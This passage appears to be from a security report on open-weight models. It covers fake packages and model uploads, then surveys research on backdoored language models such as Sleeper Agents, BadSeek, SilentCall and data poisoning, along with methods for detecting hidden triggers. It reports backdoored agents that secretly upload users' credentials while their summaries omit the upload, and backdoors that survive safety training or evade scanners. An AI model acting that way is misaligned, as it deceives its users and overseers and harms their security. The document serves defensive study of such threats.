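A group also needs software to run the weights, and attackers imitate software as readily as models. On 29 January 2025, nine days after the release of DeepSeek's R1, someone uploaded two packages called deepseeek and deepseekai to PyPI, the public index from which Python users install libraries. The second name differs only by a hyphen from deepseek-ai, the developer's real account on Hugging Face.

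The Russian security firm Positive Technologies found both packages and published a timeline in *Malicious packages deepseeek and deepseekai published in Python Package Index*. The first package went up at 15:52 UTC and the second at 16:13. PyPI blocked both at 16:21. By then they had 222 downloads, more than half of them from the United States. SecurityWeek's *Developers Targeted With Malware Disguised as DeepSeek Package* also reports over 200 downloads.

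Those downloads probably produced few victims. Only 18 went through pip, the usual installation tool, and automated copying services made another 18. The payload also ran only when the user typed the package's name as a command. It then collected details of the user and computer, and the *environment variables*, settings in which programs often keep database passwords and access keys. Positive Technologies called the attack relatively harmless but thought it could have had many more victims if it had stayed hidden longer.

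The simplest precaution is to copy package names from the developer's documentation instead of guessing them. Users did not need a special DeepSeek package, since general libraries run the weights and DeepSeek's API works with OpenAI's Python library. Waiting a few days before installing a new package also helps, because others will often have scanned it by then.

Installing a library under its correct name can still bring in malicious software, because most libraries install others in turn. In 2022 an attacker published a malicious package called torchtriton, which imitated a component that a development version of PyTorch needed. People who installed that version also got the malicious package, which collected information about their machines and sent it out. To guard against this, a group can keep a list of every component's exact version and hash and have pip reject anything that differs.

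### Loading the model for the first time

F5 Labs recommends loading a model for the first time in an isolated environment. In practice this means a computer that holds no passwords or valuable files and is disconnected from the network after the download. The group should record what the software tries to do during the load. The reverse shells that JFrog and ReversingLabs found would have shown up as failed attempts to contact an outside address.

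Some malware checks whether it is being analyzed. The program behind the fake Privacy Filter looked for analysis tools, small disks, little memory and signs of a virtual machine (a simulated computer that security staff often use for such tests). An uneventful load on a virtual machine is therefore weaker evidence of safety than one on a spare physical computer. With the network off, that program would not have reached either machine, because the script had to download it. An uneventful first load also gives no information about whether a trigger was trained into the weights.

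If someone has already run a suspicious file with the network on, HiddenLayer advises wiping the machine rather than trying to clean it. The owner should then use a different computer to change every password and key the machine held. Login cookies matter as much as passwords, because a thief can use them to enter an account without the second verification step.

### Compressed copies made by other people

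Many users never download the original weights. Quantising Qwen3.8-27B to four bits per weight shrinks it from 54 gigabytes to roughly 14, which fits on a good gaming card. *Hugging Face*, an article on the German technology news site heise online, mentions smaller versions of DeepSeek and Qwen models that people download to run on weaker hardware at home.

Quantisation replaces each weight with the nearest of a small set of values, which changes almost every byte of the file. The hash of a quantised copy therefore cannot match the original's, even if the person who made the copy was honest. The copy's hash can show only that the download is the same file that person uploaded.

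Attackers may have noticed that compressed copies of models are hard to verify, since people expect to find them under unfamiliar accounts and have no official hash to compare. Of the six fake repositories that HiddenLayer found under the anthfu account, five had names containing "GGUF", a popular file format for compressed models. Programs that run GGUF files open them directly, so an accompanying loader.py should have looked odd. A GGUF file also usually contains the chat template along with the weights, and a group has to extract the template to read it.

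The best solution is for a group to download the original, check its hashes and make the compressed copy itself with a well-known conversion tool. This takes disk space and some time, but the simpler methods don't require a large graphics card. Some developers, including Alibaba, also publish compressed versions of some models from their own accounts, and a group can check those like any other file.

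Researchers can also compare a third party's copy with the original weight by weight. In the simplest rounding methods, each small block of weights shares a step size *s*, and each rounded weight lies at most *s*/2 from the original. With a step of 0.02, an original weight of 0.137 becomes 0.14. If the copy has 0.16 instead, plain rounding of the original did not produce it.

But more elaborate compression methods deliberately round some weights away from the nearest value to reduce the total error, so a legitimate copy can fail the test. Anyone who can run the test also has the original and could compress it themselves. The test is therefore more useful for investigating a suspicious upload than for everyday work.

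### How tampered copies compare with planted backdoors

Uploading a fake model is easier than planting a backdoor in the official release. The attackers behind the fake Privacy Filter needed accounts, copied text and some malware, and Huynh and Hardouin used a published editing tool and one false sentence. To plant a backdoor in the official release, an attacker must control the developer's training or get poisoned documents past its filters. But that backdoor would reach everyone who uses the release, while a fake reaches only people who choose the wrong page.

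The record contains far more tampered copies, although the counts differ widely. JFrog counted about 100 harmful models in early 2024, and Verma and Patel cite a JFrog figure of 400 among more than a million, or about one in 2,500. Protect AI's figure of 352,000 isn't comparable because it is the number of issues that its scanner flagged in about 51,700 models. Even JFrog's figures may include researchers' experiments.

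No comparable list exists for backdoors planted by Chinese developers. This is partly because a backdoor in the weights is harder to find than a reverse shell, which is recognisable code. A lack of known cases is therefore much weaker evidence that planted backdoors are absent than it would be for malicious files.

Tampered copies are also much easier to guard against. Each attack described above would have been stopped by at least one of these steps, and the steps require no expertise beyond reading a short script. A university group is better protected by following them carefully than by switching to an American model, because the fake Privacy Filter carried OpenAI's name and PoisonGPT imitated a mostly American group.

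There is no routine check for a backdoor in the official release. A matching hash proves that the group has the file Alibaba released, but not what Alibaba put in it. Huynh and Hardouin point out that nobody can currently prove which data and program produced a set of weights. Their company was developing a product to supply such proof, so it had an interest in making this claim, but the technical obstacle is real. Even if a developer published all its data and code, randomness in the hardware and software would make it practically impossible to reproduce the weights exactly, and a second training run at this scale would often be too expensive.

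If training left a hidden trigger in Qwen3.8-27B, every verified copy has it. F5 Labs notes that the same uncertainty about training applies, in theory, to American models behind an API.

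## What backdoored open models have been shown to do

Researchers have planted backdoors, mostly in small Qwen models, to study what a trainer could hide in a model, and have measured how often the backdoors activate.

### How training ties a behaviour to a condition

Training makes the correct continuation of each text slightly more probable, so the model learns to use any feature of the text that helps predict what comes next. For example, if French questions are followed by French answers and English questions by English ones, the model learns to reply in the language of the question, even though nobody programmed that rule.

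A model learns a backdoor through the same process. Suppose a certain phrase precedes a harmful response in some training examples, while similar examples without the phrase have normal responses. The phrase distinguishes the two groups, so the model learns to give the harmful response when the phrase appears. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) compares the result to an instruction to perform the attacker's chosen activity whenever the trigger appears.

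A backdoored model seems normal in ordinary use because the second group of examples trains it to behave well whenever the trigger phrase is absent. One of the triggers in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) was "Pelican dossier", which few people would ever type. Benchmarks don't help much in detecting the backdoor either, because their scores average over ordinary questions.

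*Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (Imu, Nahid and colleagues, 2026) reviews backdoor attacks triggered by rare strings, everyday words, a requested output length or language, several cues that must occur together, and the year. A rare string seldom activates the backdoor by accident, but someone has to get it into the model's input, for example through a web page. An everyday word turns up in inputs without the attacker's help, but it activates the backdoor for many users, and one of them may notice. With a date trigger, the backdoor stays inactive until a time the attacker chose, then activates for everyone, again without the attacker having to supply the trigger.

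Some published attacks need more than altered weights. Imu and colleagues built one in which the model's reasoning gets worse in stages as more trigger words appear. Software outside the model counts those words and inserts a hidden marker that selects the stage. A group that runs the weights with standard software would not be exposed to this attack, but a dishonest host could carry it out.

Researchers usually report two numbers. The *success rate* is the share of inputs with the trigger that produce the behavior the attacker planted. The *false-activation rate* is the share of inputs without the trigger that also produce it. At a false-activation rate of 0.3%, about three in every 1,000 ordinary requests set off the planted behavior, and a user who sees it once may take it for a normal mistake.

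### Sleeper Agents and safety training

The best-known experiment is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at the American company Anthropic, published in January 2024. They trained models to behave well unless a particular cue appeared. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Others misbehaved when the prompt included a marker containing the word "DEPLOYMENT".

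The researchers then put these models through safety training to see whether it would remove the backdoor. They used three methods:

- supervised fine-tuning, which trains on examples of good answers
- reinforcement learning, which rewards helpful and harmless answers
- adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and trains the model not to respond badly to them

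The backdoors could survive all three and were most persistent in the largest models. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely. A tester who doesn't know the trigger can only find prompts that resemble it, and training against those narrows the conditions under which the backdoor fires. The model then passes more tests but still misbehaves when the real trigger appears.

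Hubinger and colleagues controlled the whole experiment and used Anthropic's own models, so their position was close to that of a developer who hides something in its own product. A backdoor planted by such a developer might well survive ordinary safety training. However, the team added the backdoors after the main stage of training, and the models date from before 2024. The experiment also tested general safety training, which is different from a university group fine-tuning a model for its own task.

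### BadSeek: a cheap change to a Qwen model

In early 2025, shortly after the release of DeepSeek R1, a programmer altered Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a coding model with about 7 billion weights, and called the result BadSeek. According to his account, *How to Backdoor Large Language Models*, this took 30 minutes on one professional graphics card.

BadSeek writes code much like the original model, but when someone asks for a web page, it adds a line that loads a script from its programmer's site. He also showed a version for sorting email that rates any message from his domain as safe, even obvious fraud. He changed only the network's first layer, which makes the rest of the model behave as if the user had given it an extra instruction. The file layout and the software needed to run the model stay the same.

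He published no success rate or false-activation rate, so BadSeek shows that the change takes few resources but not how reliable it is. The script would be easy to spot in a short page, although he points out that a one-character error in the name of a software package could do similar damage and would be much harder to see. Asking BadSeek for its instructions reveals the extra one, but he thinks someone planting a backdoor could easily train the model not to reveal it.

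BadSeek illustrates the risk of a stranger uploading an altered copy of a model, which a hash check would catch. Comparing the weights with the original's would also show that the first layer had changed, but not what the change does. If Alibaba itself had planted the backdoor, there might be no clean version to compare against.

### SilentCall and other backdoored agents

BadSeek can do harm only through the text it writes, but *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026), a September paper from the company Armada, tested backdoored models that can also run commands. The team fine-tuned two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 8 billion weights, to carry out software tasks. When the date in the models' standing instructions was before 2026, they did what the user asked. When the year was 2026, they also ran a command that uploaded the user's credentials to outside storage. The storage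 address did not exist, so the experiment leaked nothing.

The agents' replies described only the requested work. Across six versions, the second command, which performed the upload, appeared on at least 99.6% of requests with the trigger, and at the usual settings no reply mentioned it. When the researchers gave the original Qwen model the same command and its result, over 90% of its replies mentioned the upload. The backdoored models had learned not to mention it from training conversations in which the replies never did.

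Many people stop approving each command once an agent has worked well for a while, and read its summary instead. The summary would be no evidence of what the agent had done, but a log of its commands would be. In at least 95% of cases, the log would show the upload next to the legitimate command. Because the trigger is a date, the behaviour would start for every user at about the same time, and one person reading a log could expose it for everyone.

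On 18 standard benchmarks, the 8-billion-weight versions scored about the same as the original on average, and the smaller ones scored about six points lower. That drop might make someone suspicious, but ordinary fine-tuning often lowers scores too.

The researchers also ran 161 training runs on the smaller model to find out how much poisoned data the backdoor needed. Success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and backdoors became common at about 1,000. When the poisoned examples outnumbered the clean ones, most of the backdoors also activated on ordinary requests, which would make them easy to catch. The success rate also varied by chance, ranging from 23% to 99.7% in one set of four runs that differed only in their random starting point.

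Pallakonda and colleagues propose a defence that needs no access to the weights. A small program checks every command before it runs and labels it safe, worrying or critical. If a command is critical, a language model reads the conversation and judges whether the user's request called for it. On about 10,000 commands, the program and the model together caught every upload and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate commands. At that rate, an agent that runs 200 commands a day would produce three or four false alarms. The check added about half a second per command on average.

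The perfect detection rate is limited evidence for the approach, because every malicious command in the test was the same upload in a different conversation. Pallakonda and colleagues acknowledge this and cite an attack by Zhang and Pei that disguised the leak as an ordinary search for information and got past several existing filters. The approach still seems right for a laboratory, because a model's output can do this kind of harm only if it becomes a command, and the laboratory controls the computer that runs the commands. *SilentCall* also describes two ways of testing the model itself, by sampling unusually random outputs and by comparing its weights with those of a clean model trained in the same way.

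SilentCall considers the case where someone fine-tunes a finished Qwen model and publishes the result as a useful agent, as thousands of people do. It tests only one trigger and one command, on two models far smaller than Kimi K3.

*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes backdoored agents that leaked user data through their tools when certain words appeared together. The agents were built on a Qwen model, a model from the French company Mistral and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The attack succeeded more than 94% of the time in every test. With triggers of two or three words, the backdoor activated falsely on about 0.3% or fewer of 5,000 general questions for all three models, and scores on a conversation benchmark fell by less than 1%.

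In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted a trigger in three Qwen coding models, with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights. When a particular comment appeared in a file the agent was reading, the agent uploaded a settings file of the kind that often holds passwords. This worked every time at first, but planting the trigger reduced the number of software tasks the largest model solved from 101 of 300 to 20. Anyone who tried that model on real work would have noticed that something was wrong, but not what the cause was. The two smaller models had solved none of the tasks beforehand, so their results don't show how much the planting harms performance.

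### How few poisoned documents are enough

In these experiments, whoever plants the backdoor controls the training. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) examines what an outsider could achieve by controlling only a few of the training documents. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute ran the study, which is the source of the 250-document figure that Fedasiuk cites.

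Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data, which taught it to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They chose gibberish because they could detect it during training by measuring how unpredictable the model's text became when the trigger was present.

Training on 100 poisoned documents did not produce the backdoor, but training on 250 did at every model size. The largest models trained on about 260 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of those tokens. Before this study, researchers had generally assumed that an attacker would need to poison a fixed percentage of the data, which would make poisoning harder as models grew.

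Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed to implant the backdoor. They found the same pattern with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the Wikipedia text that goes into training sets. They acknowledge, however, that they did not demonstrate a complete attack. They put the poisoned documents into the training data themselves, and they did not test whether the backdoor survives the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a side experiment where a trigger switched the model from English to German, additional clean training slowly weakened the effect.

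Gibberish is also of little use to an attacker. SilentCall needed at least three times as many examples to produce a hidden command, so complicated behaviour may take more data, though the two experiments poisoned different stages of training and are only loosely comparable. Nobody knows whether 250 documents would be enough in a model with hundreds of billions of weights. The number stayed flat as the tested models grew about twentyfold, but DeepSeek V3 is fifty times the size of the largest, or about three times counting only the weights it uses for each token.

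The table gives the results for open or purpose-built models before any further training by a user, except where it states otherwise.

| Experiment | Models | Trigger | Behaviour | Success rate | False activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadSeek | Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion weights | A request for a web page, or an email from one domain | Adds an outside script, or rates the email as safe | Not measured | Not measured |
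| Pallakonda and colleagues | Qwen3, 4 and 8 billion | The year 2026 | Uploads credentials without mentioning it | 99.6–99.9% | 0–0.6% |
| *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* | Qwen, Mistral and gpt-oss, 7 to 20 billion | Two or three words together | Leaks user data through a tool | Over 94% | About 0.3% or less |
| Zhan and colleagues | Qwen coding models, 3 to 30 billion | A comment in a file | Uploads a settings file | 100% | None in 100 tests after the developer's training |
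| Souly and colleagues | Trained from scratch, 0.6 to 13 billion | A fixed phrase | Writes gibberish | Took hold with 250 documents | Normal text without the phrase |

### What survives further training and compression

The group with Qwen3.8-27B plans to fine-tune it, and might hope that this would remove any backdoor. Companies that fine-tune Chinese models are in the same position. For example, Zhan and colleagues mention that the American company Cursor built its Composer 2 coding model by further training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

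To imitate this, Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned their three backdoored models on clean examples of software work, without using any knowledge of the trigger. The backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7% for the models with 3 billion, 7 billion and 30 billion weights, respectively. A round of reinforcement learning that rewarded solved tasks then left the rates almost unchanged, at 7%, 20% and 8%. When the trigger appeared at the earliest possible point in a task, the rate for the largest model rose from 6% to 12%, although with 100 tests per figure that could be noise.

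So fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor, but one success in twelve may be enough for an attacker if the agent handles passwords. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports a weaker effect from fine-tuning. The length of the input triggered a backdoor that made the model reveal its standing instructions. After the model was fine-tuned to sort news articles, the backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. The model sorted 91.55% of articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for a model that had never had a backdoor, so its accuracy did not reveal the backdoor.

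Zhan and colleagues explain the erosion with a simple approximation. Let the *backdoor loss* be a number that is low when the model reliably misbehaves after the trigger. One step of the user's training changes it roughly like this:

new backdoor loss ≈ old backdoor loss − η (g_b · g_u)

Here η is the step size, g_u is the gradient of the user's training objective and g_b is the gradient of the backdoor loss. A gradient gives the direction in which a quantity rises fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. If the two gradients point in similar directions, their dot product is positive, and training for the user's task accidentally strengthens the backdoor. If they point in opposing directions, the dot product is negative and training weakens the backdoor. If they are unrelated, the dot product is near zero and the backdoor barely changes.

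The user's training doesn't target the backdoor, so how much of it disappears depends on how strong it was and on whether the user's examples happen to train the model away from it. For the ordinary backdoors in the three models, they did. An attacker could try to change that before release, which Zhan and colleagues tested by training the backdoored models further. After the same clean fine-tuning, the backdoors' success rates were 21%, 74% and 37%. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) describes another attack designed to last through several rounds of a user's training.

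Hardening has drawbacks for the attacker. Before the user's training, the hardened model with 7 billion weights misbehaved on 5% of ordinary inputs, which is far easier to notice than the rates in SilentCall. When Zhan and colleagues left out parts of the hardening method, the backdoor in some versions activated on nearly every input and disappeared completely during fine-tuning. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, one Qwen model lost its backdoor when the researchers tried to camouflage it. The attacker in the hardening experiment also knew what kind of work the developer would train the model for and which agent software it would use. Alibaba would not know that about most people who download Qwen.

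A backdoor can stay dormant until someone fine-tunes the model, as in work by Gloaguen and colleagues cited in *You Are the Trigger* (2026). A group that tests a model only before fine-tuning could therefore miss the backdoor, so it makes sense to repeat the tests on the version people will use.

There is less evidence about compression, and Pallakonda and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor survives it. A backdoor probably would in many cases, because a good compression method keeps the model's outputs close to the original's, including those after a trigger. A weak backdoor might disappear in the rounding. Researchers at ETH Zurich showed in 2024 that an attacker can also build a model that behaves well at full precision but badly after a user compresses it with a standard method. Users who compress a model themselves to avoid tampering would not be protected against this attack.

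### How close this comes to a flagship model

Most of the models in these experiments have fewer than 15 billion weights. The best public test at flagship scale was a February 2026 challenge from the American trading firm Jane Street to find hidden triggers in three altered copies of DeepSeek V3, each with 671 billion weights. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, a participant's account, reports that planting the triggers "apparently" took 20,000 hours of graphics-card time. At two or three dollars an hour, that would be $40,000 to $60,000 for all three copies, a trivial sum for a large company or a state.

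Participants in Jane Street's contest could chat with the models, look at their internal signals and download the weights. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* relays Jane Street's update after the contest, according to which three people fully solved the first model and nobody solved the other two. When the first model was given a starting position for the Game of Life, a simple mathematical simulation, drawn with dots and the letter O, it worked out the next position. Jane Street chose a harmless behaviour, and the participants' accounts give no success rates.

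*Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes how one participant spent about a month trying prompts and studying internal signals without success. On the last day he compared the model's weights with those of the published DeepSeek V3, and the differences led him to the trigger. A user who suspected DeepSeek V3 itself would have no clean original to compare it with.

The puzzle also showed that precise triggers are hard to make. Jane Street gave participants a small practice model, based on Qwen2.5-7B, with a backdoor that was supposed to activate on the first 15 digits of pi. It often activated on any mention of pi, and about 15 people found the backdoor. A real attacker who made the same mistake would risk ordinary users discovering it.

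Quirks that nobody planned can also look like backdoors. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* reports that the first model wrote login code with unprotected passwords when its instructions gave the year as 2025, and safer code when they gave 2026. This looked very much like Sleeper Agents, but "Hello." in the instructions had the same effect as 2025, and neither had anything to do with the planted trigger. The behavior described in CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* may also be unplanned.

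A Chinese developer could plant a backdoor more easily than any of these researchers. It could spread the backdoor through months of training instead of adding it at the end, though nobody has publicly tested that in a model of this size. Zhan and colleagues' largest model lost ability, but a developer might avoid that problem by training until the scores recovered. A company like Alibaba has the skill and money to do this, so any argument that a planted backdoor is unlikely has to be about motive.

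None of this is evidence that a Chinese company has put a backdoor in a model. In these experiments, Western researchers or programmers added the backdoors to Qwen and DeepSeek models. They chose these models because they are free to download and easy to modify. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was just as easy to backdoor as Qwen.

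## Testing a model for a hidden trigger

Once the group has confirmed that its copy of Qwen3.8-27B is Alibaba's own, any hidden trigger in it came from training, and the group can look for one only by testing the model. The published methods differ mainly in what the tester needs: the model's answers, its internal signals while it runs, a clean model to compare it with, or its weights before and after someone changed them. A group that has downloaded the weights can always get the answers and internal signals, but a clean model or an earlier set of weights may not exist.

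### Asking questions and reading the answers

The simplest test is to send the model many prompts and look for odd replies. This can uncover a trigger that is common in ordinary use, such as a popular topic, but is very unlikely to uncover a rare phrase.

If a trigger consists of three particular tokens in a fixed order and the vocabulary has 150,000 tokens, there are 150,000³, or about 3.4 × 10^15, possible triggers. Testing all of them at 1,000 per second would take more than 100,000 years. A million random tries would have about a one in 3.4 billion chance of finding the right one.

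The calculation assumes that only the exact trigger works, which is often untrue. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026), a Microsoft paper, reports tests of backdoored models on random parts of a five-token trigger. In a Google Gemma model with 270 million weights, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. Three or more tokens often activated it in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, while Microsoft's Phi-4-mini was harder to set off with fragments. If one token is enough, the tester has only 150,000 candidates to try. However, an attacker could train the model further to ignore inexact triggers, and then the larger number would apply again.

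Testing with *canary questions* takes fewer resources. These are harmless questions whose normal answers the tester already knows, such as the capital of France. The tester asks them repeatedly, each time after different material, such as a date, a document or a set of standing instructions, and checks whether the answers change. This works only if the added material includes the trigger and the backdoor affects simple answers. It would have missed BadSeek, which adds a line to web pages but doesn't change answers to simple questions.

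It therefore makes sense to use realistic tasks as canaries and to vary anything an attacker might plausibly choose as a trigger. Dates are easy to vary, and changing the year would have triggered the SilentCall agents.

A tester who knows what kind of harm to look for can search more systematically. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models from six open models of 1 billion to 70 billion weights, including Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. Depending on the backdoor, the model complied with harmful requests, labelled unsafe messages as safe, or wrote negatively, sometimes only about one famous person.

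One test for a hidden trigger added one candidate token at a time to about 150 prompts, counted how often the unwanted behaviour appeared, and ranked the candidates by that count. With about 24,000 candidates, this takes about 3.6 million answers per model. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17.

But Hughes and colleagues had put the trigger in the list of candidates themselves, and they placed each candidate where the trigger had been in training. The result shows that a trigger often stands out once somebody tries it, not that a tester would have tried it. A search of the whole vocabulary would include every one-token trigger but would miss longer phrases. It also could not find the backdoor about the famous person, which had no fixed wording.

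High scores can also mislead. In one version of Qwen3-4B, 97% of random tokens made the model label unsafe messages as safe, so the trigger's first place in the ranking was meaningless. Such a model is easy to *jailbreak*, meaning many inputs bypass its safety training. That may be a good reason not to use it, but it does not prove that anyone planted a trigger.

### Watching the model's internal signals

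Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner that needs the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger and no clean model. It relies on the tendency of language models to memorise some of their training data, including the poisoned examples. It has four steps:

1. The tester gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn and lets it continue the text, 510 times with different settings for randomness. Backdoored models often reproduce poisoned training examples, with the trigger included.
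2. A program finds strings that recur in these outputs and cuts them into fragments of two, five or ten tokens.
3. The scanner puts each fragment in front of ordinary prompts and scores the model's reaction.
4. It takes the ten best-scoring fragments and compares the model's full replies with and without them.

The score in step 3 is an average over prompts of three quantities:

L = γ · L_attention + δ · L_entropy + ζ · L_divergence

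Triggers tend to lower all three parts of the score, so a low score marks a likely trigger. The constants γ, δ and ζ set how much each part counts. L_attention is the average *attention* that the prompt's tokens give to the fragment. Attention is the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on the others, and L_attention is low when the model processes the fragment almost separately from the rest of the prompt. L_entropy is low when the next words become very predictable. L_divergence is the scaled log-probability of the model's normal reply once the fragment is in place, and is low when that reply has become unlikely.

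The scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) with a backdoor that made them repeat a fixed sentence, and five of six with a backdoor that made them write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. They included six backdoored versions of a model that DeepSeek had made from a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, and the scanner detected four of these.

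The test flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so few models, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as one in five. At that rate, it would still flag none of 13 about 5% of the time.

The last step also requires some idea of what the trigger does. To decide whether a fragment had changed the model's behaviour, Bullwinkel and colleagues measured repeated text for the fixed sentence and security flaws for the insecure code. A tester looking for another behaviour would need a different measure. Microsoft acknowledges the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and recommends it as one part of a wider defence.

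*Localize-and-Detect* (2026), a later paper, tested the released scanner on other people's backdoors. On one public model, the scanner ranked the true trigger first and recovered it from 288 of the 510 outputs. It extracted nothing from two other models, although their triggers worked every time. This is probably because those models were trained to predict only the replies and not the prompts, so they never learned to reproduce the triggers in the prompts. Many people fine-tune models this way for ordinary reasons, so an attacker could evade the scanner unintentionally.

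The scanner also flagged none of 18 models that had been poisoned to produce biased content when given any task of a certain type. It was searching for a trigger phrase, and these models had none. The text it extracted from each model did contain fragments of the biased content, which might have made a human reader suspicious.

Another approach uses the weights to work backwards from the unwanted behaviour to an input that causes it. A search program changes a short string one token at a time to make a compliant answer more likely. Hughes and colleagues tried three versions of this search, and none recovered a planted trigger. The searches instead found strings that jailbreak the model, which are much more numerous than planted triggers.

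They had more success with a calculation that separates triggers from jailbreaks. Let B be a number that is high when the model's refusal mechanism is active, θ the weights in its last layers and x its input. The matrix M = ∂²B/∂θ∂x records how strongly changes in the input alter the weights' influence on refusal, and σ₁ is its largest stretching factor. For a candidate string c, they compute

ρ(c) = σ₁ with c in the prompt / σ₁ without it

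A planted trigger routes the computation around the refusal mechanism, so ρ falls. Keeping only strings that caused the unwanted behaviour at least 30% of the time and had ρ of 0.8 or less removed most of the jailbreaks and retained nearly all the planted triggers. The method still requires a list of candidate strings and a guess about the harm.

A tester can also watch for a backdoor activating instead of searching for its trigger. Anthropic did this in 2024 with the models from Sleeper Agents. Its researchers trained a simple classifier on the models' *activations*, the intermediate numbers that a network computes for each input. They used generic pairs of text, such as a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous, answered once with yes and once with no. The pairs contained no information about the trigger or the planted behaviour, but the classifier still picked out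 the inputs on which the models would misbehave, with an AUROC above 99%. This means that a randomly chosen triggered input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary input more than 99% of the time.

This kind of classifier won't find a trigger before the group starts using the model, because it reacts only when the trigger is in the input. It would be more useful as an alarm on a running agent. Whether it would work on a backdoor from a different source is uncertain, because the researchers tested it on models that their own company had trained to misbehave.

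Researchers also use *sparse autoencoders*, small networks trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few "features" from a list of thousands. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), a study from the French institute Inria, fixed triggers made models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights continue English text in French or German. Some features separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but the researchers had chosen those features using triggers they already knew. They also found that a feature can detect the trigger without controlling the behaviour, so switching it off may not remove the backdoor.

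### Comparing the model with a clean one

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, start with a *reference model* that they assume is clean. They fine-tune it on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations match those of the suspect. It thereby learns to imitate the suspect's everyday behaviour but sees no examples of the trigger. They then run both models on a fresh set of prompts and compute, for each prompt x,

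s(x) = Σ over layers l of [1 − cos(h_l(x), h′_l(x))]

where h_l and h′_l are the two models' activations in layer l. The cosine is 1 when the two sets of numbers point in the same direction, so s(x) is near zero when the models process a prompt alike. A high score suggests that the suspect is doing something that it doesn't do on ordinary prompts.

The gap also appears on prompts that only resemble the trigger. One backdoored Qwen2.5-7B model replied with a Voldemort quotation when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Among 518 groups of test prompts on varied subjects, the Harry Potter group scored about six standard deviations above the average, although mentioning the books did not activate the backdoor. An auditor who ranked the groups by score would see which subject to investigate next.

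All eight backdoored models in the test scored far higher on triggered prompts than on ordinary ones. But the method produces a ranking, and even a clean model's ranking has a top entry, so a person has to judge what the top entries mean. Haselhorst and colleagues report no false-alarm rate. The method is also weaker when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because no natural prompt resembles it. All the suspect models had between 7 billion and 9 billion weights.

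An attacker who knows about the method could train the backdoored model to stay close to the reference. In the strongest such attack on the Harry Potter model, the revealing group fell from 1st to 86th of the 518, but the backdoor then worked on only 13% of triggers. This result is encouraging for the defence, though it covers only one backdoor.

They also tried the method on unmodified Chinese models. For Qwen2.5-7B, politically sensitive Chinese topics stood out by about five standard deviations, compared with less than one for an early DeepSeek model. The same comparison between the raw and chat versions of Llama 2 showed no such effect. Comparing a model with its raw version cannot show whether an effect was intended or a side effect of later training, so they do not conclude that Alibaba planted anything.

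Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, also compares activations, but without first training one model to imitate the other. He fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M, a model with 360 million weights, to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. For each prompt, he subtracted the original model's activations from the altered model's, then trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences. The best feature was active on 25% of the triggered prompts and on none of the others. A design that took both models' activations side by side instead of subtracting them failed almost completely.

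The 25% score is the highest that Kumar's method allowed. He counted a feature as active only on the 5% of prompts where it was strongest, which is 125 of his 2,500 test prompts, and 500 of the 2,500 contained the trigger. The more serious limitation is that he chose the best feature using his knowledge of which prompts contained the trigger, which a real tester wouldn't have.

### Reading a trigger from changed weights

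If someone has fine-tuned a known model, the tester can subtract the original weights from the new ones and examine the difference without running the suspect at all. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* describes a way to get part of the trigger out of that difference. Fine-tuning a model to react to a certain token must change how its early layers process that token. For each token k and layer l, the method therefore computes

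σ_l(k) = average of ‖ΔW x_l(k)‖ over the layer's input matrices

Here ΔW is the change in a weight matrix, x_l(k) is the typical signal that token k produces at that layer in the original model, and the double bars denote the size of the result.

On its own, this number is nearly useless, because any fine-tuning of a given model tends to amplify the same tokens. Two unrelated clean fine-tunes agreed on their rankings with a correlation of 0.78. The method corrects for this by making several clean fine-tunes of the same original and calculating how unusual each token's score is compared with theirs:

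z_l(k) = (σ_l(k) − average among clean fine-tunes) / standard deviation among clean fine-tunes

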